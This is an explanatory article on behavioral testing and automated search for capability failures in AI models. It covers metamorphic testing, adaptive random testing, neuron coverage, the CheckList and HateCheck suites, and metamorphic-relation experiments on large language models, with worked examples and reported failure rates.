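# Behavioral testing and automated search for AI capability failures

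## Software testing before language models, and what a failure region is

Behavioral testing examines an AI system from the outside. A tester writes inputs aimed at one skill, such as handling negation or adding up prices, checks the outputs, and looks for a pattern among the wrong ones. In automated search, a program picks or writes the inputs, using the results so far to decide what to try next. Both methods look for capability failures, meaning wrong answers or broken skills, and preferably ones that ordinary evaluation would miss. Most of the ideas come from software engineering, where people had argued for decades about how to test a program when nobody can say what its output should be.

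### Black-box tests and the oracle problem

In black-box testing, the tester gives a program an input and judges the output without looking at the code. White-box testing also uses the code, for instance to record which lines ran. The most familiar test is the unit test, which calls one small part of a program with a fixed input and compares the result with an answer the programmer wrote beforehand. For example, a unit test might check that a sorting function given the list 3, 1, 2 returns 1, 2, 3. The input and the expected output together make up a test case.

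Testers also distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the code, from a failure, which is the wrong behavior that appears when some input reaches the defect. A program can have a fault for years without failing if nobody supplies an input that triggers it.

To notice a failure, a tester needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is right. In a unit test the oracle is a stored expected answer, but often no such answer exists. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. A tester can easily confirm that every step of the returned path exists, but confirming that no shorter path exists means solving the whole problem again with another program, which may have its own faults. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about such "non-testable programs" in 1982, and software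 engineers now call the difficulty the oracle problem. The problem is severe for language models because a request for a summary or for advice has many acceptable answers and no stored one.

### Metamorphic testing

Suppose a program claims to compute the sine of a number to 100 significant figures. Nobody knows the hundredth figure of sin 1.234. But every x satisfies

sin(π − x) = sin x,

so the tester can run the program on 1.234, run it again on π − 1.234, and compare the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, and the tester has shown this without knowing either value. A rule of this kind, which links the outputs for two or more related inputs, is a metamorphic relation.

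The method goes back to the 1998 report, in which Chen and colleagues argued that testers waste information when they study only the tests that fail and discard those that pass. They proposed assuming that the program still has a fault after a test passes, and using that test to build the next one. One of their examples is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Their faulty version skips one element whenever it moves to the upper half. It correctly finds 25 at position 6 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The follow-up tests search for the neighbors of 25, which are 18 and 40, and the program finds neither.

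Another example in the report, a program that solves systems of linear equations, shows that a metamorphic relation can expose a fault even when a good oracle exists. The tester can check a solution by substituting it back into the equations, and the faulty program's solution to one three-by-three system passes this check. Swapping two equations should not change the solution, but when the tester swaps the second and third, the program reports that the system has no solution.

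If a metamorphic test finds a broken relation, something is wrong, though the test doesn't show which of the two outputs is incorrect. A relation that holds is only weak evidence that the program is correct, since a program that returned zero for every x would also satisfy the sine relation. Somebody must also know the domain well enough to think of the relation. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this and left a general procedure for finding relations to future work. Relations for language are looser than those in trigonometry. For example, rewording a question should not change the answer, but a test of this depends heavily on whether the rewording kept the meaning.

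### Failure regions, and why average accuracy hides them

In the older literature, a failure region is the set of all inputs that make a given program fail (*VPP-ART*, 2021). The failure rate is the share of all possible inputs in that set. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the shapes a failure region can take when the input is a pair of numbers, which can be plotted on a plane: a compact block, a long thin strip, or a scatter of isolated points. Blocks and strips are more common than scattered points.

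For language models, the term "failure region" has taken on a newer and more useful meaning. It is a set of inputs that share a describable feature and on which the model fails far more often than it does on average. Some researchers call this a failure mode, slice or bug. The definition uses failure rates because a language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, dealt with this by running each input several times and counting it as a pass if at least half of the answers were right. Without a describable feature, the tester has only a list of mistakes. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, a model sorting short texts into categories mistook descriptions of companies for descriptions of buildings, apparently because the texts mentioned the places where the companies operated.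 A developer might dismiss one such error, but after seeing two or three can name the problem and fix it by adding a sentence to the instructions or a few worked examples.

Standard evaluation in machine learning is not designed to find such regions. Developers split their data at random, train the model on one part, and report its accuracy on the rest. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compares this to testing a program that misbehaves on exactly one input, the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef, which random inputs will practically never hit. The paper's analogous example is an image classifier that mistakes faces with red noses for cars. A random sample of photographs will probably not reveal this error, because such faces are rare in photographs.

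The arithmetic is short. Suppose that the inputs in some region make up a share q of everything users ask. A test case drawn at random from the same stream of questions falls outside the region with probability 1 − q, and n independent test cases all fall outside it with probability

(1 − q)^n.

If q = 1 in 10,000 and n = 3,000, a respectable size for a test set, the probability that the test set contains no examples from the region is about 0.74. If the system answers ten million queries a day, about 1,000 of them fall in the region, and if it fails on 80% of those, users encounter about 800 failures a day. These figures are invented but not extreme.

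Even a test that lands in the region doesn't help much. If the model is right 95% of the time overall, 3,000 tests produce about 150 wrong answers, and the tester would have to notice that one of them belongs to a family of failures. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the region either, because repairing it completely would raise accuracy by at most 0.008 of a percentage point, while the sampling error on a test of that size is about 0.4 of a point. A tester would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of drawing even one example from the region, and each test needs an oracle. That estimate also assumes that the test set mirrors what people really ask, and most benchmarks fall short of that.

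### Adaptive random testing

Choosing each test based on the earlier ones can reduce the waste of blind sampling. Adaptive random testing, which T. Y. Chen and two colleagues introduced in 2001, is the classic example. Several researchers had independently observed that inputs that cause failures in ordinary programs tend to lie close together, and the method relies on this pattern. If failing inputs cluster, passing inputs do too, so an input far from everything that has passed so far has a better than average chance of failing.

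The original algorithm, as Huang and colleagues set it out, keeps a list E of the inputs that it has already run without a failure. At each step it draws a handful of random candidates, measures the distance from each candidate c to its nearest neighbor in E, and runs the candidate for which this distance is greatest. In symbols, it picks the c that maximizes

min over e in E of dist(c, e).

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 100, and the program has passed on 20 and 70. Of two candidates, 30 and 95, 30 is 10 away from the nearest known pass and 95 is 25 away, so the algorithm runs 95.

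The method works best when failures are rare and sit in one compact block, and when the input has few dimensions. On twelve numerical routines, Chen and two co-authors measured gains over random testing of between 1% and 52%. Neil Walkinshaw and Gordon Fraser later tried eight units from two open-source libraries, and their results ranged from a 2% loss to a 9% gain. Both sets of figures appear in a survey by Huang and colleagues, which also lists 131 empirical studies of the method up to 2017. More than half of them used simulations, in which the experimenter places an artificial failure region, most often a square, in the input space. These simulations assume that failures cluster, which is the same assumption the method relies on. Over 55 studies planted artificial faults in programs, and only 12 detected real ones.

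A further problem is that "close" is harder to define for text than for numbers. Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether a string is a valid date. The usual measures, which count the characters that differ, put "2019-01-31" nearer to "2019-01-3X" than to "1998-12-24", yet the program should accept both dates and reject "2019-01-3X". Among the string-handling programs in their survey, adaptive random testing ranged from several times better than random testing to clearly worse, depending on the program and the variant of the method.

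Yoon and colleagues found the same problem with language models. They took 46 prompt templates (fixed instructions with a gap for the user's text), each with a pool of up to 1,000 inputs and known answers, and asked what order a tester should run the inputs in to find failures early. They tried several measures of the distance between texts. One calculates how much space is saved by compressing two texts together instead of separately. Another compares short fragments of the texts. A third compares the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to capture meaning. The scores below run from 0 to 100. Higher scores mean that failures appeared sooner, and a random order scores about 50.

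| Task in Yoon and colleagues | Compression | Short fragments | Embedding | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions to a destination | 82.6 | 67.3 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Order of adjectives | 64.6 | 56.3 | 36.5 | 48.8 |
| Sorting texts into categories | 51.9 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 50.1 |
| Reasoning about colored objects | 40.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 48.6 |

Over all 46 tasks, the compression measure beat random order by a statistically significant 7% or so on average. The fragment and embedding measures did not beat it significantly, and on the colored objects task all three did worse than random order. Inputs that cause failures may well lie close together in text too, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell in advance which measure of closeness suits which task.

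Researchers also disagree about what the next test should be far from. Classical adaptive random testing is meant to find new faults, so a second failure next to the first is a wasted run. Yoon and colleagues thought this was the wrong goal for language models, because several similar failures help a developer see the pattern. When they measured distance only from inputs that had passed, they found failures slightly sooner. The algorithm in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) instead scores a new failing input by its distance from the failures already in the archive, which favors finding many different regions over mapping one. Both choices are reasonable for testers with different goals.

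### Neuron coverage

Software testers have also long decided where to look next by finding the parts of a program that no test has reached. They measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that at least one test has run. Low coverage is a problem because tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never run.

Code coverage doesn't work for neural networks, because a network runs the same short loop of multiplications for every input, and what it does depends on millions of learned numbers. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input achieved 100% code coverage for most of the systems they tested. Their system, DeepXplore, instead measures neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons, the network's small computing units, whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The single input that ran all of the code covered less than 10% of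 the neurons.

DeepXplore also needed an oracle, so it compares several networks trained separately for the same job and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If one driving model steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. This method misses an error when all the models make the same mistake. Starting from an ordinary input, the program makes small changes that increase both the disagreement and the neuron coverage. It chooses these changes using the networks' gradients, which give the effect of each change to the input on the output. It found thousands of errors in 15 models, on average one per second on a laptop. In one case, a driving model that had steered correctly turned into the guardrail when the program darkened the picture a little.

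Researchers soon adapted other software testing methods to neural networks. *TensorFuzz* (2018) applied coverage-guided fuzzing, in which a program mutates inputs at random and keeps those that reach parts of the tested system that earlier inputs did not. Another group split each neuron's range of values into sections and counted how many the tests had covered.

But it was never clear that covering neurons has much to do with finding faults. DeepXplore's errors do not settle the question, because its search rewarded disagreement as well as coverage. An early study stated its finding in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), where robustness is how well a model's answers survive small changes to the input. In the most direct test on language models, *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven coverage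 measures to five models built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the five were old and small, such as BERT and GPT-2. They compared inputs that made a model fail with inputs that merely contained random noise. If coverage tracks faults, the failing inputs should add much more coverage than the noisy ones, but they added only 0.32% more. Using coverage to guide the writing of new tests raised the yield of failures by only a few percent.

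Coverage did rise with the variety of the test set in most of the configurations that Ren and colleagues tried, but a tester can measure that variety without looking inside the model. The analogy with code probably fails here, because a line that has never run is clearly untested, whereas the same neurons can take part in both right and wrong answers. Seeing a neuron active is therefore little evidence that the model has learned the right rule. Counting active neurons also requires access to them. Yoon and colleagues note that most of the strongest language models are closed, so a tester outside the company can only send text to a remote server and read what comes back.

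## Capability checklists, from 2020

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) used people's knowledge of language to list the skills that a language task needs, then tested each skill separately. They called the method and its free software CheckList. Unlike choosing inputs at random or by distance, this method requires knowledge of language. A language model trained as a single piece has no separate component for negation or dates that a unit test could call, so the tester can only set small problems that need the skill and look at the whole model's answers.

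### Capabilities and test types

The tester fills in a table with capabilities as its rows and types of test as its columns. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested ten capabilities to start with and expected users to add others for their own task. The examples below come from their tests on three tasks: judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral (sentiment analysis), deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and answering questions about a short passage.

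| Capability | Example of correct behavior |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" are different questions |
| Taxonomy (synonyms, opposites, categories) | Becoming more optimistic is the same as becoming less pessimistic |
| Robustness | Swapping two neighboring letters in a tweet leaves its sentiment unchanged |
| Named entities | Replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet leaves its sentiment unchanged |
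| Fairness | "I am a black woman" is neutral |
| Order of events | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive |
| Negation | "The food is not poor" is not negative |
| Coreference (what a pronoun refers to) | If Melissa and Antonio are friends and "he is a journalist", the journalist is Antonio |
| Semantic roles (who does what to whom) | If Richard bothers Elizabeth, the person bothered is Elizabeth |
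| Logic | Two questions are duplicates whichever comes first |

There are three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks one behavior with a set of simple labeled examples, like a unit test. An invariance test changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same, as in the Cuba example. A directional test changes an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make its sentiment more positive.

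Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, like the one for the sine function, so they work on text that nobody has labeled. Ribeiro and colleagues ran theirs on real tweets to airlines. To exclude tiny changes, they counted an invariance failure only if the predicted label changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1. Some cells of the table stay empty. In their worked example, the negation row has only a minimum functionality test.

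### One negation test, from template to score

Writing hundreds of sentences by hand is slow, so the tester writes one template and a list of words for each gap. One of CheckList's negation tests uses the template

I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

Suppose the tester fills the gaps from these lists:

- NEGATION: didn't, don't, can't say I, wouldn't say I
- POS_VERB: love, like, enjoy, appreciate
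- THING: food, flight, service, seat, coffee

The software forms every combination, which gives 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 sentences from 13 entries. All 80 should be classified as negative, so the whole set needs only one label. The score is the failure rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of test cases. If the target model labels 26 sentences positive or neutral, its failure rate is 26/80, or 32.5%.

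The tester can then sort the failures by what went into each gap, to find a failure region that a developer can understand. Suppose 20 of the 26 failures contain "can't say I", and only 20 sentences in the test contain that phrase. The model then fails on every sentence with that phrase, and on 6 of the other 60, or 10%.

These 80 cases are weaker evidence than 80 unrelated sentences would be. Five more nouns would double the count to 160 without testing any new form of negation. The word lists also need care, because one bad entry makes many labels unreliable. If the verbs included "recommend", the template would produce "I didn't recommend the flight", which may only report what somebody did.

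The software includes a masked language model, which guesses a missing word from its context, to help testers come up with words. Given "I really {mask} the flight", it suggests *enjoyed*, *liked*, *loved* and *regret*, and the tester sorts the suggestions into positive and negative lists to reuse in other tests. The software also comes with lists of first names, cities, countries, religions and nationalities.

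### What the first tests found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained further on film reviews. The table gives the failure rate in percent on five minimum functionality tests, with an example sentence from each.

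| Example sentence | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor. | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| I used to hate this airline, although now I like it. | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
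| Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No. | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

All three commercial services failed almost every test in which the negation came at the end of the sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues chose to report tests with high failure rates, so these are some of the worst results. On short sentences with a plainly positive or negative adjective, the services failed only 4.0%, 15.0% and 2.8% of the time.

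Ordinary evaluation had given little sign of the problem. About 18% of the film reviews in the benchmark's validation set contain a negation, and on those reviews BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. The contrast with the behavioral tests is sharpest for BERT, since RoBERTa handled a negation at the end of a sentence well, though it still failed about half of the tests in which somebody asks a question and answers "No". A review that contains "not" usually contains many other words that indicate its sentiment, which may be how a model that handles negation poorly scored above 90%.

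The other tasks showed the same pattern. BERT and RoBERTa both beat the measured human accuracy on a benchmark of duplicate questions from the website Quora. Yet BERT failed 98% of the tests of whether two questions were duplicates when, for example, one was about eating *before* 10pm and the other about eating *after* 10pm. A larger BERT model scored 93.2 out of 100 on a reading comprehension benchmark, but it failed every time when the passage was "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and the question was who is *not* an actor.

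Templates also let a tester change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the reading model passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the names, making the man the doctor, it wrongly picked the woman 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the model wrongly picked the woman more often than the man.

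### The two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues had invented the method and written these tests themselves, so they also watched others use it. They first approached the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service, which already ran public and in-house benchmarks, including one for negation, and had spent years fixing errors that customers reported. In a session of about five hours, the team proposed roughly 30 tests and implemented about 20 with the researchers' help.

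The researchers had not shown their own tests to the team, which reinvented many of them and added some new ones, such as hashtags with the words run together ("#IHateYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). The team found many bugs it had not known about and said it would make CheckList part of its routine. This is good evidence that a mature product can have basic failures its developers have missed. It is weaker evidence for the checklist itself, because no comparable team spent five hours looking for bugs without one. Ribeiro and colleagues also did not report how many bugs the team found or whether it fixed them.

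The other study had a comparison group. Eighteen people with some experience of language technology, eight from industry and ten from academia, each spent two hours testing how well BERT detects duplicate questions. One group got no guidance, a second got short descriptions of the capabilities, and a third got the descriptions and the tools for filling templates. All participants wrote only minimum functionality tests. They rated each failure they found from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use), and the last row shows how many were rated 3 or higher.

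| Average per person | No guidance | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Test cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or more | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |

With only six people in each group, the study can detect only large effects. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the rise from 2.2 bugs found to 5.5 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The further rise to 6.2 is smaller than its standard error, so the study cannot show that templates helped people find more bugs. Templates clearly helped people write more test cases. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that people without templates sometimes tested the right idea with too few sentences to expose the failure.

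The bug counts depend on the testers' own opinions. A new person who had written no tests rated the same bugs and got nearly identical totals, which is reassuring, but this was only one person's check. The ratings also don't measure how often real users would meet the bugs. The list's authors already knew that this model failed tests in these categories, an advantage the list might not have elsewhere.

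### HateCheck and other descendants

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used the method next, and put more work into deciding what belongs on the list. Their suite, *HateCheck*, tests programs that detect hate speech, which they defined as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. They read earlier studies of errors and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organizations that monitor online hate or support its targets. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hateful posts to condemn them, so the researchers added counter-speech to the list.

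Röttger and colleagues kept 29 of 59 candidate behaviors. Eighteen are ways of expressing hate, and the other eleven are types of harmless sentences that look similar. For example, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from a hateful test case. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, with five checking each case. The researchers then discarded every template that had produced a case with a doubtful label, which left 3,728 test cases.

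They tested two BERT models, each trained on a different hate-speech dataset, and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. On denials of hate such as "No Muslim deserves to die", the BERT models were right 12.8% and 12.0% of the time and Perspective 3.8%. SiftNinja scored 96.2%, but only because it labeled nearly everything harmless, and it caught just 9% of the hateful cases. Without the matched pairs of hateful and harmless sentences, a tester could have mistaken that bias for skill. The templates differ only in the group they name, so the results can also be compared across groups. One BERT model was right on 34.9% of the cases about women and on 69% to 74% of those about each of the other six groups.

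*What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021) applied the idea to models that read clinical notes and predict patients' outcomes. The tester changes a characteristic of the patient in the note and checks whether the prediction changes. A characteristic such as age can affect a patient's risk, so a changed prediction isn't necessarily an error, and someone with medical knowledge has to judge the result. Three models reacted very differently depending on the text they were first trained on.

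The template software was harder to use in languages other than English. It can choose between "a lawyer" and "an engineer", but *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) explains that it cannot make several words agree, as many languages require. For *XTREME-R* (2021), translators put a small set of templates into 49 languages. Most languages needed about 550 words, but Russian needed 1,043 because it required extra templates. Literal translations can also sound strange. One Japanese question about who is less calm came out as something like "Who is more not calm?"

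*Multilingual CheckList* (2022) describes several ways to make Hindi tests, from machine translation with human correction to writing them from scratch. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) relied on language experts and covered ten languages, with 27 tests in most of them. It dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) applied the method outside language, to an agent that plays a strategy game by predicting the consequences of possible moves and searching through them. Instead of templates, the tester writes rules that the predictions should never break. One kind of rule covers a single predicted state. For example, a player can't have soldiers of a type that none of their buildings produces. Another kind covers the step from one state to the next, such as the rule that a base can lose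 health but never regain it. A third is an invariance test in which the tester swaps the two lanes of the map, which should not change the predicted chance of winning.

AI researchers who tried the system found previously unknown flaws in the agent. However, the method is no longer purely black-box, because the tester reads the agent's predictions as well as its moves. It works only when a person can understand those predictions.

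### Checklist tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published results from the original CheckList suite on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from similar tests, some of them run on slightly older models.

*AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the CheckList software to fill another set of human-written templates, this time for sentiment analysis. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 2.2% of the resulting cases and GPT-3.5 failed 1.9%, against 18.0% and 18.7% for the larger and smaller versions of Meta's Llama 3. On pairs of similar sentences, the same four models failed 6.5%, 25.2%, 28.1% and 50.9%, in that order. The better models no longer had much trouble with simple sentiment templates, but failure rates still varied by task and model.

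Comparing these rates with those of 2019 is risky because the templates are different. Xing and colleagues also found wrong labels among them, and filtered these out by a vote of older models. The 2019 RoBERTa failed only 4.8% of the sentiment cases, not far behind GPT-4o, but it was one of the models voting on the labels, which probably lowered its failure rate.

HateCheck allows a closer comparison because later researchers ran the same suite. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives average error rates for three open models under several definitions of hate speech. On denials of hate, Llama 3 was wrong 37% of the time and Google's Flan-T5 22%, far below the 87% to 96% for the BERT models and Perspective. Error rates did not improve on counter-speech that quotes hate. Llama 3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%, compared with 67% to 84% for the BERT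 models and Perspective. Llama 3's nine worst tests all consisted of harmless sentences, so it seems heavily biased towards labelling text as hateful.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapts HateCheck to Southeast Asian languages and includes stronger models. It tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and nine smaller open models. Its F1 scores, which run up to 100, reward a model both for catching hateful posts and for not flagging harmless ones. On Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, o3 scored between 80 and 89, and DeepSeek between 66 and 77. Most of the models caught threats and slurs reliably. Counter-speech was still the hardest category, and denials of hate were also difficult. Ng and colleagues attribute the counter-speech errors to the hateful words that such posts repeat, much as Röttger and colleagues did in 2020.

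In the most recent study, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions from six benchmarks, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly. This is a directional test, because any sensible answer to the new question must then differ from the old one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer in 52% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Six open models did so in 37% to 71% of cases, and more often when they were more confident of the original answer.

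This resembles the question about who is not an actor, which BERT always failed. But few people ask for a city that isn't the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. The result shows that these models handle explicit negation unreliably, but not that ordinary users often run into the problem.

### What a checklist misses

The most serious objection to the method is that testers find only the failures somebody thought to look for. The study with 18 people partly addresses this. Participants without guidance tested little beyond vocabulary, synonyms and typos, while those given the list covered every capability on it. A list therefore reminds testers of things they know but forget. It can also prompt new ideas, as when the Microsoft team suggested testing long texts separately from short ones. But testers will still miss any category that neither they nor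 the people who wrote the list have thought of.

Interviews like those behind HateCheck gather test ideas from more people, but they tend to turn up failures that users have already met. Some known problems are also left off the checklist because nobody can label them. Röttger and colleagues left out hateful humor because people disagree about which jokes are hateful, so an area where models may well fail went untested.

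The labor of writing tests also limits the checklist. Xing and colleagues report that *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (Bhatt, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that a person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates covering one or two capabilities. A full set for a single task takes between half a day and two days.

Another possible criticism is that template sentences are unlike real ones. Xing and colleagues give the example "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight." When they used an automatic classifier to rate the quality of template sentences, it rated none as high and 19% as low. For real film reviews, it rated 8% as high and 6% as low. Invariance and directional tests partly avoid this problem because they can start from real text.

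A failure on an odd sentence is still a real failure. BERT's high score on film reviews containing a negation and its failures on the templates are both correct measurements. The benchmark is a reasonable guide for someone who only wants to sort film reviews, but anyone planning to use the model on other kinds of text should worry more about the template failures, because the clues that help the model with reviews may be missing in that text. In both cases, the failure rate on a template doesn't estimate the error rate in use, because the tester chose which words went into the gaps.

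Passing a test proves little. The three commercial services passed simple fairness tests with sentences such as "I am a black woman", but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Suppose a template can produce many thousands of sentences and a model passes on 300 drawn at random. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of passing on all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but only for sentences from that template.

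Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated such worries by presenting CheckList as a complement to benchmarks, and Röttger and colleagues presented HateCheck the same way. This defense is fair, since testers can use a benchmark to estimate how often a model errs on typical inputs and a checklist to show that a particular skill is broken. But neither method shows how many failure regions remain, even within the listed capabilities, and later testers found failures in topics where a model had passed its CheckList tests.

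## Invariance and perturbation tests, from sentence classifiers to large language models

CheckList's invariance and directional tests need no labels. This made them more valuable when language models moved from classifying sentences to answering questions and writing summaries, because few developers have labeled answers for the text their users send. Software engineers applied the same idea on a much larger scale under its older name, metamorphic testing. Some of their data had labels, so they could measure how many errors the method misses.

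### One relation implies another

Let f be the target model, so that f(x) is its output for the input x. A metamorphic relation between two inputs has the form

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If the inputs satisfy the relation R_i, the outputs must satisfy the relation R_o. Testers call x₁ the source input and x₂ the follow-up input, which a program usually makes by changing x₁. A violation occurs when R_i is true and R_o is false. If R_i is false, the outputs need not satisfy R_o, so a reported violation is a false alarm.

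Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) give an example with a paraphrase in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. Here R_i is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and R_o is f(x₁) = f(x₂). GPT-4 had to decide whether a premise supported, contradicted or left open the claim that a man was performing. It first answered, correctly, that the premise left this open, because he could have been playing at home. After the paraphrase, it answered that the premise supported the claim, which violated R_o.

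In a directional test, R_o is an inequality. Suppose a model scores sentiment from 0 to 1, and the tester changes "The film was good" to "The film was very good". R_i is "x₂ is x₁ with an emphasizing adverb added", and R_o is f(x₂) ≥ f(x₁). If the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, the model violates R_o, even if the tester doesn't know the right score for either sentence. R_o uses ≥ because a strict inequality would raise a false alarm whenever the first sentence already scored 1.

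Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023) showed in *METAL* how to produce such relations in bulk, using templates with gaps for the model, the task and the change to the text. One template requires the same output after a harmless change, such as swapping letters, and another requires a different output after a change of meaning, such as replacing a word with its opposite. For summaries and other long outputs, the templates measure the distance between two texts instead of requiring them to match. With 13 kinds of change, the program could generate hundreds of relations. Google's PaLM generally did better than the other two models tested, ChatGPT and Llama 2. But as Cho and colleagues point out, Hyun and colleagues did not check by hand how many of the violations were real errors.

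### When two answers count as the same

A program can easily compare labels, but free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to turn each answer into an embedding, then scored how similar the embeddings were. They settled on thresholds of 0.8 for similar answers and 0.4 for dissimilar ones.

The failure count depends on the cut-off as well as on the target model's answers. Suppose a tester rewords five questions, and the similarity scores for the five pairs of answers are 0.92, 0.75, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.30. If a score below 0.8 counts as a violation, the model fails four of the five tests. With a cut-off of 0.6 it fails two, and with 0.4 it fails one.

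Cho and colleagues started from a cut-off of 0.6 and read a preliminary sample of output pairs. To reduce false alarms, they then chose cut-offs that kept only 75% of the genuine violations. In a later column, *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) acknowledged that the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle". Violation rates from studies with different cut-offs are therefore hard to compare, even if the studies used the same relations and model.

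### The LLMorph experiments

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language. From these they collected 191 relations covering 24 tasks and implemented 36 of them in a program called LLMorph. They applied it to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether a premise supports a claim, scoring sentiment, and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text.

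For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 inputs from a standard dataset. They used ordinary code to make simple changes, such as typing errors, and an open model, Hermes 2, to make harder ones, such as paraphrases. They ran the original and changed inputs on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, for a total of 561,267 tests.

These models were already old when the study appeared in November 2025. The version of GPT-4 was from November 2023, and Cho and colleagues left newer reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 to future work. The results are therefore more useful for understanding the method than for understanding the models people use now.

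On average, the models broke the relations in 18% of tests. GPT-4 did so in 14%, Llama 3.1 in 18% and Hermes 2 in 21%. The rate varied far more between relations than between models, from 0% for some relations to 80% for others.

| Change to the input in Cho and colleagues | Expected output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Chain two implications, so that A implies B and B implies C | A does not contradict C | 0% |
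| No change at all | Same | 10% |
| Change the capitalization | Same | 10% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence at the end | Same | 11% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Replace some characters at random | Same | 23% |
| Add a negation | Different | 27% |
| Remove the keywords | Different | 39% |
| Swap two names joined by a one-way relationship, such as parent and child | Opposite relationship | 80% |

The study pays too little attention to the row with no change. When the models received exactly the same input twice, the program reported a violation 10% of the time. Those violations can come only from randomness in the model's answers or mistakes in comparing them. Changing the capitalization produced no more violations than leaving the text alone. A good part of the 18% average is therefore probably not caused by the changes, though subtracting 10 points from every figure would be too crude because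 the mix of tasks differs somewhat from row to row.

Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failing tests nine times and concluded that randomness was not a major concern. Of these tests, 62% failed in at least six of the ten total runs, but only 28% failed every time. To find out whether typing errors hurt a model, a tester should compare the violation rate for typing errors with the rate for unchanged text on the same inputs.

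### Consistent errors pass

The datasets had labels, so Cho and colleagues could check whether the answer to each source input was right. This check splits the tests into four groups, whose shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in 27% + 10% = 37% of tests. The relations flagged 10 of those 37 points, so they caught only

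10 / (10 + 27) ≈ 27%

of the cases in which the model's original answer was wrong. The other 73% passed.

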